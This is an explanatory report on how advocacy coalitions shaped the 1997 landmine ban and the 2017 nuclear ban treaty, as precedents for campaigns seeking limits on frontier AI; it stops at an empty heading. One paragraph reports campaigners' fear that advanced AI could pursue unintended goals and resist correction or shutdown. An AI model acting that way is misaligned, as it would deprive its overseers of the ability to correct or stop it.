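# Advocacy campaigns in treaty-making, from landmines to advanced AI

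## What does an advocacy campaign do in a treaty negotiation?

Only states can make treaties, along with a few bodies they have given that power, such as the European Union. Non-governmental organisations have still played a large part in several treaties since the 1990s. One coalition pressed for the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, and another for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A third, Stop Killer Robots, has called since 2013 for a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Other groups now want governments to agree on international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the weapons campaigns are their closest precedent.

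Here, a campaign is a lasting coalition of organisations in several countries that pursues one shared demand on governments. An open letter is just a signed text, and an expert risk statement is one in which scientists or other authorities warn of severe danger from AI. Such a text can make news around the world in a day, but usually nobody has the job of following it up in negotiations a year later. A think tank has staff who may well draft treaty clauses, but it doesn't need to keep partners in dozens of countries to a shared position. An official expert panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, answers questions set by governments and reports its findings without lobbying for a treaty. These categories overlap, since campaigns publish open letters and think tanks join campaigns.

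The three weapons campaigns share an approach called humanitarian disarmament, which seeks to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that draws on interviews with fourteen campaigners, describes the aim as reducing the human suffering and environmental harm that arms cause. Older arms control tried to keep rival arsenals in balance, so it could do little unless the rivals took part. A humanitarian ban can start with whichever governments are willing. Its supporters count on stigma to influence the rest, meaning disapproval that makes a weapon harder to keep even for states that have not joined the treaty. They therefore prefer a complete ban to rules on use. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2012) attributes the stigma on landmines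 and cluster munitions to the absolute form of the bans.

### From agenda to monitoring

A treaty starts when its subject gets onto the agenda of a body where governments have to respond to it. A government normally has to put it there, but a campaign can collect evidence of harm, name the problem and find a government willing to raise it.

The next step is the negotiating mandate, a formal decision by states to begin negotiating, which fixes the subject and often the legal force and deadline of the result. The nuclear ban had an unusually complete mandate. According to the United Nations' *UN Conference on Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons*, a working group of states under a Thai chairman recommended negotiations, and in December 2016 the General Assembly adopted resolution 71/258. The resolution called a conference for 2017 in New York to negotiate "a legally binding instrument to prohibit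 nuclear weapons". It also said that the Assembly's rules of procedure would apply unless the conference agreed otherwise, and that civil society would take part. Only states could vote for that resolution, but a campaign can lobby for each phrase in such a text, because a mandate to "discuss" a weapon can keep diplomats busy for years without producing a treaty.

Whoever writes the first draft of a treaty has an advantage. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs or shells that scatter many smaller ones, was negotiated at a conference in Dublin. Under the conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure* (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008), a text dated four months earlier was the "basic proposal", and delegations that wanted something else had to propose amendments, normally in writing and a day ahead. A campaign has no right to propose amendments,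 but it can give wording to a delegation that does. This works much better if the wording is ready and a lawyer has already reviewed it.

States formally settle the content of a treaty by adopting its text, either by vote or by consensus. Beforehand, the campaign counts the states that support the text and tries to persuade those whose support is in doubt.

States then sign the treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that a state that signs a multilateral treaty usually takes on no positive obligations yet, but must refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It becomes a party through ratification, which means depositing a document in which its head of state, head of government or foreign minister declares that it will be bound. (A state that missed the signing can accede in a single step.) The interval between signature and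 ratification gives governments time to get approval and pass laws at home, and generally has no time limit. The treaty enters into force once it meets its own conditions, typically a minimum number of ratifications. States adopted the recent agreement on marine life in the high seas in June 2023, and according to the United Nations it met the conditions in September 2025, for entry into force in January 2026. During this period, a campaign's work moves from diplomats to ministries and parliaments, where its national member groups have contacts.

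After that, somebody has to check whether the parties comply with the treaty. States report on themselves and meet to review progress, and only they can amend the treaty or leave it. But the campaigns' reports have long been key sources on how states carry out the disarmament treaties, according to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. This work is expensive, and funding for humanitarian organisations worldwide fell by more than 30 per cent between 2024 and 2025. One campaigner the clinic interviewed described research that her organisation could no longer do.

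### Observers and lead states

Campaigners attend treaty negotiations as observers, who may speak when the chair allows it but have no vote. The terms of admission vary. Under the provisional rules for meetings of the parties to the nuclear ban treaty, which the United Nations (2022) circulated, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) is admitted by name, while other organisations have to apply weeks ahead and show that their purposes fit the treaty's.

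States grant this access and can narrow it. At the organisational meeting for the nuclear ban talks in February 2017, Iran proposed that organisations should "attend" rather than "participate", and only if no state objected. According to *States discuss rules for nuclear ban negotiations* (Pytlak and Acheson, 2017), Ireland replied that it could not accept a rule that let a single state exclude an organisation, and that the mandate for the talks, resolution 71/258, used the word "participation". More than a dozen delegations wanted to keep the paragraph as drafted. The word stayed because it was in the mandate, adopted two months earlier, and a compromise on how states could object to an organisation went into a footnote. The states then held an informal session that civil society could not attend.

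Observers have fared worse elsewhere, most of all under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This UN treaty has 128 parties, adds rules on particular weapons through protocols, and has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Non-governmental organisations may take part in its meetings as observers, according to the United Nations' *Meetings and Documents*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, and the parties met informally instead. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* says that a year earlier observers had to leave the room on the last day, and delegations discussed the next mandate on autonomous weapons in private. Both accounts are partisan in tone, because Reaching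 Critical Will is the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation that belongs to the campaigns.

A campaign therefore needs allied governments that can stay in the negotiations when observers leave. These are the lead states, or core group, which convene meetings, circulate drafts and persuade other governments. Canada did this for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2023) described a division of labour in which like-minded states start the diplomatic process and negotiate the text, civil society documents harm and supplies expertise, and the International Committee of the Red Cross gives legal advice on drafting. A friendly government can also put a campaigner on its own delegation. The Dublin rules, for example, let each state bring the advisers it required.

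### Consensus, votes and the choice of forum

"Consensus" has two meanings in diplomacy. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, consensus in the General Assembly means that members adopt a text without voting on it, and a single state can prevent this by asking for a vote. The majority can still adopt the text by winning that vote. According to a United Nations note on procedure, each member of the Assembly's committees has one vote, and a majority of those present and voting decides. Under a strict consensus rule, which the CCW uses, no vote is available, so any single state can block a decision.

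Negotiators of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, faced both a consensus rule and a majority vote within a few days. Their conference in March 2013 could adopt the text only by consensus, and Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. Supporters then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with the same three states opposed and 23 abstentions, as DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts.

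The sponsors of the cluster munitions ban negotiated it entirely outside the UN. States could take part fully in the Dublin conference only if they had first subscribed to a declaration in favour of a ban; others could attend as observers at Ireland's invitation. Under the rules, delegates had to seek general agreement, but if that failed, two-thirds of those present and voting could decide a matter of substance, not counting abstentions. The conference adopted the convention without a vote, but I suspect those who wanted to weaken the text kept in mind that one was possible.

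The choice of forum therefore largely determines who holds a veto, and campaigns argue about the forum as hard as they do about the text. But even without a veto, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a government that would have blocked the text under consensus can stay out and keep the weapon. How effective the treaty is then depends on which governments stay out and whether outside pressure influences them.

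### Two accounts of how the pressure works

Political scientists have two well-known explanations of how people without votes or armies influence governments. Keck and Sikkink, in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), studied networks of activists who work together across frontiers, from the anti-slavery movement to human rights groups in Latin America. In their best-known idea, the "boomerang", citizens whose own government will not listen send information to allies abroad, who get other governments and international organisations to put pressure on it. This happened in Argentina after the military took power in 1976. Relatives of people the security forces had disappeared got no help from the authorities. They and local rights groups passed testimony to organisations abroad, the United States cut military aid, and in 1979 an inter-American commission came to investigate.

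A treaty campaign can take the same indirect route by having a friendly government raise the question at the negotiating table. But the boomerang strategy depends on somebody abroad having leverage over the target, and few have much over a great power. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) observed in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that networks of this kind can rarely coerce powerful states and have to persuade them.

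Their own article explains how norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, spread. In the first stage, promoters with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few states one at a time. If enough states agree, the process reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" begins, in which governments join because others have, seeking legitimacy or esteem. In the last stage, people no longer argue about the norm. Their main example is votes for women. The first women's rights convention in the United States met in 1848, but it took until 1930 for twenty countries to adopt women's suffrage, each under strong pressure from its own suffrage movement. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, including countries with no such pressure at home.

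"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" found that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, which would be about 64 of today's 193 UN members. Sixty states, about a third of the total, backed a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. I would not rely heavily on the fraction, because the paper also says that nobody can yet explain why tipping occurs or predict when it will. Both cases are also successes, so they tell us little about norms that reached a third and then stalled.

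Finnemore and Sikkink argue that it also matters which states adopt a norm, not only how many. Some states are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical to the mine ban, while France and Britain, both producers, were more important. The cascade did not need every critical state, and it went ahead without the United States. The US government still felt obliged to explain why it needed mines in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as a sign that the norm had taken hold, since otherwise there would have been nothing to explain. That is fair evidence of stigma, though a government that makes excuses may still keep its mines. Stigma can also fade. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all left the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing national security.

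### What the AI groups want to limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike landmines, which stay in the same category, this year's frontier models will be ordinary before long, so a treaty would have to define a category whose members keep changing.

The campaigners most fear that companies will build AI systems people cannot control. Developers train these systems on vast amounts of data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and the methods for checking what goals a system has learned are imperfect. A system much more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended and resist attempts to correct it or switch it off, and some campaigners think this could end in human extinction. Campaigners also worry that people will use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, or that a small group will use it to seize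 power. Many say that companies and countries are racing one another and none wants to slow down alone, which is their main reason for seeking an agreement between states.

Whether campaigners for a treaty on advanced AI could get one the way the weapons campaigns did can be judged by six campaign capacities and two outside conditions. The capacities are one shared demand, joint organisation across countries, evidence governments accept, access to delegations, treaty text ready to table, and monitoring after signature. The conditions, which no campaign controls, are states willing to lead and a forum in which opponents have no veto.

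## How did the landmine campaign recruit states and shape the 1997 treaty?

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a soldier or civilian steps on it or comes near it, even years after a war has ended. Armies used to lay these mines mainly to protect positions or to steer the enemy into their fire, and most of the victims were soldiers. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, dates the change to the Vietnam War. From then on, poorly trained and poorly funded forces laid more and more cheap mines where civilians lived. Governments rarely saw a legal problem in this. The International Committee of the Red Cross had raised legal concerns in the 1970s, but these led only to a protocol with minimal restrictions, which states attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980. In 1994 all states still agreed that mines were legal, but three years later most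 signed a treaty banning them.

### Six organisations and their evidence

Medico International, a German health charity, and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation started the campaign in 1991, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A campaign to sweep away danger*. Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Mines Advisory Group joined them, and the six founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. None was especially large or rich, but they already worked in mined countries, and their deminers, doctors and human rights researchers could describe the damage first-hand.

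The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) made one demand, a complete ban on using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines. Its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) recounts that it then held conferences around the world, partly to train local groups in lobbying. By October 1999, Rutherford reports, it had more than 1,400 member organisations in some ninety countries. National groups, which knew their own ministries and parliaments, could therefore do much of the work of recruiting governments. Belgium became the first country to ban mines by law, in March 1995. The campaign also kept a public list of the governments that favoured a total ban, which was awkward for those not on it. By May 1996 more than forty governments supported a ban.

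According to Rutherford, campaigners used victims' stories and alarming totals to get mines into the news, then used the same facts to argue about the law. In the late 1990s, the US State Department estimated that 59 to 69 million mines were in the ground. The law of war already requires armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers and forbids weapons that cause suffering out of proportion to their military purpose. The campaigners told governments that mines broke both rules and had little military value anyway. Richard Price, another political scientist, whom Rutherford cites, argued in 1998 that this moved authority over the question away from states. Rutherford is a mine survivor who campaigned for the ban, so he is not a neutral source, but he does report one way the campaign was lucky. A Canadian official central to the negotiations said that the arms control agenda was bare at the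 time, so diplomats had little to distract them from mines.

The Red Cross ran a separate effort with the same aim. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes how the two efforts complemented each other. Maslen and Herby both belonged to the Red Cross delegation at the treaty negotiations, so they know the details and naturally give their employer a large part in the story. The Red Cross has to stay neutral, so it left public criticism of particular governments to the ICBL. In return it had access that campaigners often lacked, including through a network of professional officers who worked with armed forces on the law of war. Dozens of national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies also lobbied, many of them for the first time.

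### A weak review, then a deadline

France opened a diplomatic route by asking for a conference to review the CCW, which included the mines protocol. According to a timeline from the secretariat of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017), eighteen producing countries also agreed early on to moratoria on mines, and UNICEF told its national committees to start advocating against them.

The review began in Vienna in September 1995 and ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996. The parties tightened the rules, and the amended protocol makes those who lay mines responsible for removing them. But the CCW works by consensus, and mines stayed legal. The parties also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed to be exploded" by a person. The Red Cross strongly opposed the word "primarily" because a government could claim that an obvious anti-personnel mine had some other main purpose.

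As the review closed, Canada announced that it would invite governments in favour of a ban to a strategy meeting. Maslen (now Casey-Maslen) explains that Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, and his staff had concluded that the need for consensus would defeat a ban in the UN's disarmament forums. Governments that saw mines mainly as a security question preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also requires consensus.

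Fifty governments came to Ottawa in October 1996 as full participants, including the United States, France, Britain and Japan. Another 24, among them Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, only observed. The participants adopted a declaration that, as Maresca (2009) summarizes it, committed them to work for a ban treaty at the earliest possible date. In his closing speech, Axworthy invited every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign such a treaty. The delegations had not expected this, and only about fifty governments had publicly backed a worldwide ban by then. The ICBL, the president of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General supported him at once, so a government that thought the timetable absurd had to disagree with all three.

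### From fifty governments to more than 120

That December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to 0, with ten abstentions, for a resolution urging states to pursue a binding ban "as soon as possible". The vote showed wide sympathy but did not commit any state to Canada's date. A core group of governments from several regions began meeting informally, and friendly governments took turns hosting the larger conferences. The attendance figures here come from Maslen and Herby.

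| Meeting | Date | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa strategy conference | 3–5 October 1996 | 50 participants, 24 observers | Canada calls for a treaty by the end of 1997 |
| Vienna | 12–14 February 1997 | 111 | Comments on Austria's first draft |
| Bonn | 24–25 April 1997 | 121 | Debate on verification, no agreement |
| Brussels | 24–27 June 1997 | 156, of which 97 signed the declaration | Austria's third draft goes to Oslo |
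| Oslo | September 1997 | Signers of the Brussels Declaration, others as observers | States adopt the treaty on 18 September |
| Ottawa signing | December 1997 | 121 signers | Canada, Ireland and Mauritius also ratify |

More than a third of the states at Brussels left without signing the declaration, which called for a comprehensive ban on using, stockpiling, making and transferring mines. But under the draft rules Norway had announced for Oslo, only states that had backed the declaration could vote, and a two-thirds majority could settle a question if consensus failed. A government that wanted a vote on the text therefore had to endorse a comprehensive ban in public first. This requirement did officially what the ICBL's list had done informally, and the organisers of the cluster munitions conference used the same device eleven years later.

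The Oslo conference opened on 1 September, the day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines. Maslen and Herby count the resulting press coverage among the reasons for success. They also credit the chairman, South African ambassador Jakob Selebi, who finished in less than the three weeks planned. Scholars still dispute how much credit the campaign deserves, given that governments convened all these meetings and wrote every draft.

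Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's research arm, counts 122 signers at Ottawa, one more than Maslen and Herby do. The ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. In Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Williams took the treaty as proof that small and middle powers could work with civil society on humanitarian problems.

### How the text changed between drafts

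Austria circulated a complete draft within weeks of Axworthy's speech, so the ICBL and the Red Cross could argue about specific wording from the start. Austrian diplomats borrowed from the CCW talks and the 1992 convention banning chemical weapons, and produced two more versions before Oslo.

The campaigners' biggest success was the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Austria's first draft still contained the word "primarily", and opinion in Vienna was about evenly split on keeping it. The Red Cross and the ICBL pressed to remove it. Over the following months the governments most active in the process came to agree, and Austria deleted it in the March 1997 draft. The same draft exempted anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tampers with it. Some of these devices might be so sensitive that a passer-by could trigger them. At Oslo, delegates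 accepted British wording about attempts to "intentionally disturb" the mine, and several governments held that a mine that explodes at an innocent touch counts as an anti-personnel mine. The Red Cross remained concerned and kept watching how armies developed such weapons.

The Red Cross proposed the compromise on mine clearance. Austria had first proposed a five-year deadline for removing mines already in the ground, with a possible two-year extension. Delegates objected that the worst affected countries would need decades and would not join if doing so put them in breach. Some suggested fencing and marking minefields with no strict timetable. Britain, concerned about plastic mines in the Falkland Islands, asked for an exception for land of marginal value. The Red Cross proposed keeping the ten-year deadline in Austria's second draft but letting a state apply for more time, so that the other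 parties could review its progress and the help it needed. States adopted this at Oslo and applied it to all mined areas, with extensions of up to ten years at a time. The deadline for destroying stockpiles was extended from one year to four.

The Brussels Declaration did not include help for victims. The Red Cross asked that states "in a position to do so" be required to pay for care and rehabilitation, and the ICBL got social and economic reintegration added, arguing that survivors need more than surgery and physical rehabilitation. The treaty includes both. A proposal to put a duty to assist victims alongside the prohibitions in Article 1 failed.

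Other good provisions only needed defending. One was the ban on reservations, which are statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty when it joins. Austria included the ban in its first draft. At Oslo, several states tried to remove the article or to allow exceptions in wartime, but they failed, and the wording never changed.

The ICBL and Colombia wanted the treaty to bind rebel groups expressly, but they did not succeed. The first draft had an article applying the treaty "in all circumstances, including armed conflict", which was the obvious place to mention all the parties to a conflict, but Austria dropped it as superfluous. Switzerland proposed requiring states to prosecute any of their nationals who used mines or ordered their use. The conference settled for a general duty to prevent and punish violations, and more than fifty states parties still have no adequate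 law for this.

Governments disagreed about verification. Some wanted detailed checks like those in arms control treaties. Others saw the treaty as humanitarian, thought it needed few checks, and worried that inspections would discourage states from joining. The Red Cross favoured an independent body to investigate credible reports of mine use, but told governments not to let verification delay the ban. The final treaty requires parties to report every year to the UN Secretary-General and allows them to send fact-finding missions when they doubt another party's compliance.

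### The exceptions the United States wanted

At Oslo, the United States asked for three exceptions. The first was for anti-personnel mines that formed part of mixed weapons systems. The second was for activities in support of a United Nations command that had concluded an armistice, as the one in Korea had. The third was for mines on the territory of a party that did not own them, which would have let American stocks remain in allied countries. Delegates discussed the Korean exception at great length, inside and outside the hall, but refused all three.

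Negotiators also considered a transition period during which any state could delay carrying out the treaty. The United States did not think the proposed version was enough to let it join early, so the idea lapsed. Another state asked for an exception allowing it to use mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", but the others replied that any such exception would undermine the whole treaty.

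Under the CCW's consensus rule, the United States could have held out until it got what it wanted or the talks collapsed. At Oslo it had to persuade other states, and they preferred a treaty without exceptions, even if that meant the United States would not join.

### Landmine Monitor

The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. It has no inspectors, but the ICBL had already set up Landmine Monitor in June 1998 to do some of the checking itself. Landmine Monitor publishes a report every year on how governments are carrying out the ban.

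Researchers gather public information on each country's policy, production, stockpiles, clearance and casualties, and they invite governments to correct mistakes. They sometimes visit mined countries but do not work in war zones, and they have no right to enter military depots. For the 2025 edition, more than a dozen researchers covered over thirty countries, with help from ICBL campaigners. The ICBL calls the project the treaty's de facto monitoring regime. That seems fair, because governments' annual reports cover only the states that submit them.

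The campaign checks compliance with its own treaty through Landmine Monitor, so it has an interest in the result. Much of the money comes from governments, including those of Canada, Germany and Norway, and the United States pays for part of the research. Landmine Monitor still publishes findings that embarrass friendly states. Its *Major Findings* (2025) says that Greece and Ukraine are violating the treaty because Greece did not destroy its stockpile by 2008 and Ukraine did not destroy its own by 2010. It also reports growing signs that Ukraine has used mines since 2024.

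### What the ban achieved

The clearest achievement is the destruction of stockpiles. By late 2025, 94 parties had finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines in all. Clearing mined land has gone more slowly. The parties had hoped to finish by 2025, but of the 32 with current deadlines, 26 have been clearing mines for twenty years or more. In 2025, deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to the Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

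Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Rutherford put deaths at more than 24,000 a year around the time of the treaty. Landmine Monitor recorded 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024. For 2025 the figure was at least 6,929, the highest since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). These figures can't be compared directly with Rutherford's, which is an estimate of deaths alone. The Monitor also counts injuries and victims of other unexploded munitions, and it includes only cases its researchers can record.

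ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria in 2025, together about half the world total. Neither country ever joined the treaty. In Syria, many of the victims were civilians returning home after the Assad government fell. Improvised mines, which armed groups often make themselves, caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type, so the ICBL's failure to get those groups into the treaty text matters.

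Most of the large military powers are outside the treaty. A status report from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025), lists China, India, Iran, Israel, both Koreas, Pakistan, Russia and the United States among the non-members. Their conduct gives some support to the idea of stigma. Landmine Monitor lists twelve non-members as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. Every year the General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting the treaty, and no state opposed it between 1997 and 2022. In December 2024 the vote was 173 to 1, with Russia against and 14 abstentions.

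War greatly weakens this restraint. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since its invasion in February 2022, and Myanmar's army has used them every year since the Monitor began. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992 and kept the moratorium for 32 years, until it announced two transfers to Ukraine in November and December 2024, contrary to a policy it had adopted in 2022.

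### The first states to leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland announced two weeks later that it was preparing to do the same. All five countries border Russia. The four ministers said that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. The countries had been loyal members that voted for the annual resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines.

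The military case for withdrawal was weaker than the ministers suggested. Latvia's armed forces reviewed the question in January 2024 and advised against leaving, and their commander said more efficient weapons were available. The commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no current need to withdraw. Finland's defence forces said in 2022 that they did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability. The ICBL collected these statements to support its own argument, but they came from the armed forces that would have to use the mines.

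Delegates at Oslo had bargained hard over withdrawal. Some wanted to forbid it, since a state was most likely to leave in wartime, when the ban mattered most. They agreed that a state may leave on six months' notice, but that a state at war when the notice expires stays bound until the war ends. This gives a government that expects an invasion a reason to withdraw early. The five states were at peace, and UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) records that Landmine Monitor's editors accepted their departure as legal.

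Ukraine was already at war, so it was too late to withdraw from the treaty. In July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead, arguing that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances. The treaty has no provision for suspension. The ICBL replied that Ukraine had promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", and that the drafters had specifically had war in mind.

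The campaign responded to the five withdrawals with most of its old methods. Campaigners approached delegates in Geneva in June 2025 and handed over a petition with more than 80,000 signatures from across Europe. Axworthy and twenty other public figures appealed to the five governments to reconsider, and 101 Nobel laureates issued a statement of concern about landmines and cluster munitions. At least 22 parties, including Austria, Canada, Germany and Norway, also expressed concern. But the ICBL called other governments' public reaction "relatively muted", and its director urged them to speak out to prevent further departures, in a press release from Landmine Monitor (2025).

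All five states went ahead with their withdrawals. The three Baltic states ceased to be parties on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland had already indicated that they would begin producing mines. Lebanon has joined in the meantime, which leaves 162 parties, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). In the 1990s, campaigners had persuaded governments that mines were of little military use and did terrible harm to civilians. They made the same case in 2025 but failed to persuade the five governments, which now expected they might have to fight Russia.

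## How did ICAN help to win a nuclear ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined?

The landmine campaigners' argument that armies hardly needed the weapon doesn't work on the nine governments that have nuclear weapons, or on the allies they promise to protect. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, helped win a ban by going ahead without these governments. 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. By December 2026, 101 states had signed or joined it, none of them nuclear-armed.

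### A doctors' campaign changes its demand

ICAN grew out of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation that American and Soviet doctors founded in 1980. They argued that medicine could do almost nothing for the victims of a nuclear war, so the only treatment was prevention. In December 2026, Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist speaking for IPPNW at the UN, still started from what doctors do when there is no cure (IPPNW 2026).

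The doctors were frustrated with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, while all other members promise never to acquire such weapons. In return, the members undertake to negotiate on disarmament. They review progress every five years and can adopt a final document only by consensus. The 2005 review ended without a final document. Ron McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician and former co-president of IPPNW, then proposed a new campaign modelled on the landmine campaign, and IPPNW's Australian branch launched it in Melbourne in 2007.

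At first, ICAN wanted a convention that would ban nuclear weapons and set out how nuclear-armed states would dismantle them under inspection. Such a treaty makes little sense unless those states help to write it. *The Diplomacy of Resistance* (Ritchie and Egeland, 2018) describes how ICAN and many governments of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, came to accept a simple ban as an interim step. States without nuclear weapons could negotiate such a ban among themselves, though it would not bind the states that had them.

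This change also suited some diplomats. Over a series of lunches in 2009 and 2010, people who had worked together on the cluster munitions ban discussed whether the same approach would work for nuclear weapons. Norway paid for research at think tanks and for work by organisations that had been effective on other weapons. Ritchie and Egeland write that ICAN was still relatively small in 2012, when it was chosen to lead a new civil society movement and received financial help to set up an office in Geneva. Norway was therefore looking for a campaign to support at least as much as ICAN was looking for government backing. Ritchie has since contributed to a monitoring project that supports the treaty, but this finding is easier to believe because it does not flatter ICAN.

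ICAN kept a small staff and worked through several hundred partner organisations in more than a hundred countries. Its steering group of ten organisations included IPPNW, the Latin America Human Security Network and Zambian Healthworkers for Social Responsibility. According to Ritchie and Egeland, the movement usually left out civil society groups that doubted the value of a ban treaty. This helped it keep to one demand, but also meant that few people inside were paid to look for weaknesses in the plan.

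### Three conferences and a pledge

At the 2010 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a small group of states led by Austria, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland got all members to acknowledge the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. This phrase created a diplomatic opening because the nuclear-weapon states had accepted it and could not easily object when others later wanted to discuss those consequences.

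In 2012, Switzerland read out a joint statement on the suffering nuclear weapons cause, on behalf of 16 states including Nigeria, South Africa, Chile, Costa Rica and Mexico. Five similar statements followed, and 156 states supported the last, which Austria read out in 2015. Signing a statement committed a government to very little, but each one gave ICAN's national partners a modest request to make of their own foreign ministry.

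Meanwhile, three host governments held conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people:

- **Oslo, March 2013.** Norway hosted 127 governments and made ICAN its official civil society partner. The chair concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the victims of a detonation.
- **Nayarit, February 2014.** Mexico hosted 146 governments. Its chairman called for a process leading to a legally binding instrument and said the conference had reached a point of no return.
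- **Vienna, December 2014.** Austria hosted 158 governments, including the United States and Britain, which had both boycotted the first two meetings.

The doctors supplied some of the evidence. In 2012 Ira Helfand of IPPNW, drawing on climate models, estimated that a war between India and Pakistan with a hundred nuclear weapons could put a billion people at risk of famine. He raised the estimate to two billion the next year. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on how much soot burning cities would put into the atmosphere, but they gave governments in Africa and the Pacific a direct stake in wars they would have no part in.

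ICAN also presented the issue as one of equality. Its executive director, Beatrice Fihn, described a battle for power between states with and without nuclear weapons, and the campaign put Princess Leia, the rebel leader from Star Wars, on social media with the word "resist". Diplomats used similar language. South Africa's delegation told the 2015 review conference that the existing order amounted to "nuclear apartheid", and the Jamaican diplomat Shorna-Kay Richards said in a lecture that states without nuclear weapons "have agency". Ritchie and Egeland think that this rhetoric emboldened officials to back radical measures. That is plausible, but South Africa and Jamaica had their own histories with white minority rule and colonialism, and their diplomats may have associated nuclear weapons with inequality without ICAN's influence.

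At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, but no comparable treaty banned nuclear ones. Austria invited others to endorse the text, which became known as the Humanitarian Pledge. The states of Latin America and the Caribbean endorsed it as a group in January 2015, and 127 governments eventually signed up. Because the pledge did not mention a ban treaty, undecided governments could support it. ICAN could publicly count the endorsements, much as the landmine campaign had kept a list of friendly governments.

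### Winning the mandate

In May 2015 another review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty collapsed in a dispute over a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The collapse came at a good time for supporters of a ban, who could say that the established route was closed. That autumn the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a working group on disarmament for 2016.

The working group met in Geneva under the Assembly's rules, so no state had a veto, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Their allies attended and argued for small practical steps instead of a ban. In May 2016, ICAN told the group that resistance to a treaty was inevitable and pointed to support among the public and in parliaments. In August, Australia broke an expected consensus by demanding a vote on the final report. The group then voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend negotiations.

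Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa put this recommendation to the General Assembly. American officials privately instructed NATO allies to vote against it because they believed a ban could delegitimise nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing attacks by threatening nuclear retaliation. ICAN publicised the instruction within weeks. Nearly all the allies complied, including Norway, where a new government had dropped the project soon after the Oslo conference. The Assembly still approved the mandate in December 2016, by 113 votes to 35 with 13 abstentions.

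The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation on ICAN's steering group, had helped collect signatures for a petition that forced a debate in parliament. Parliament then pressed the government to attend. On 7 July 2017 the Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty, and Singapore abstained. The result was lopsided partly because of the boycott, but even if all 35 governments that opposed the mandate had come to New York and voted no, supporters would still have had more than three-quarters of the votes.

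### What campaigners got into the text

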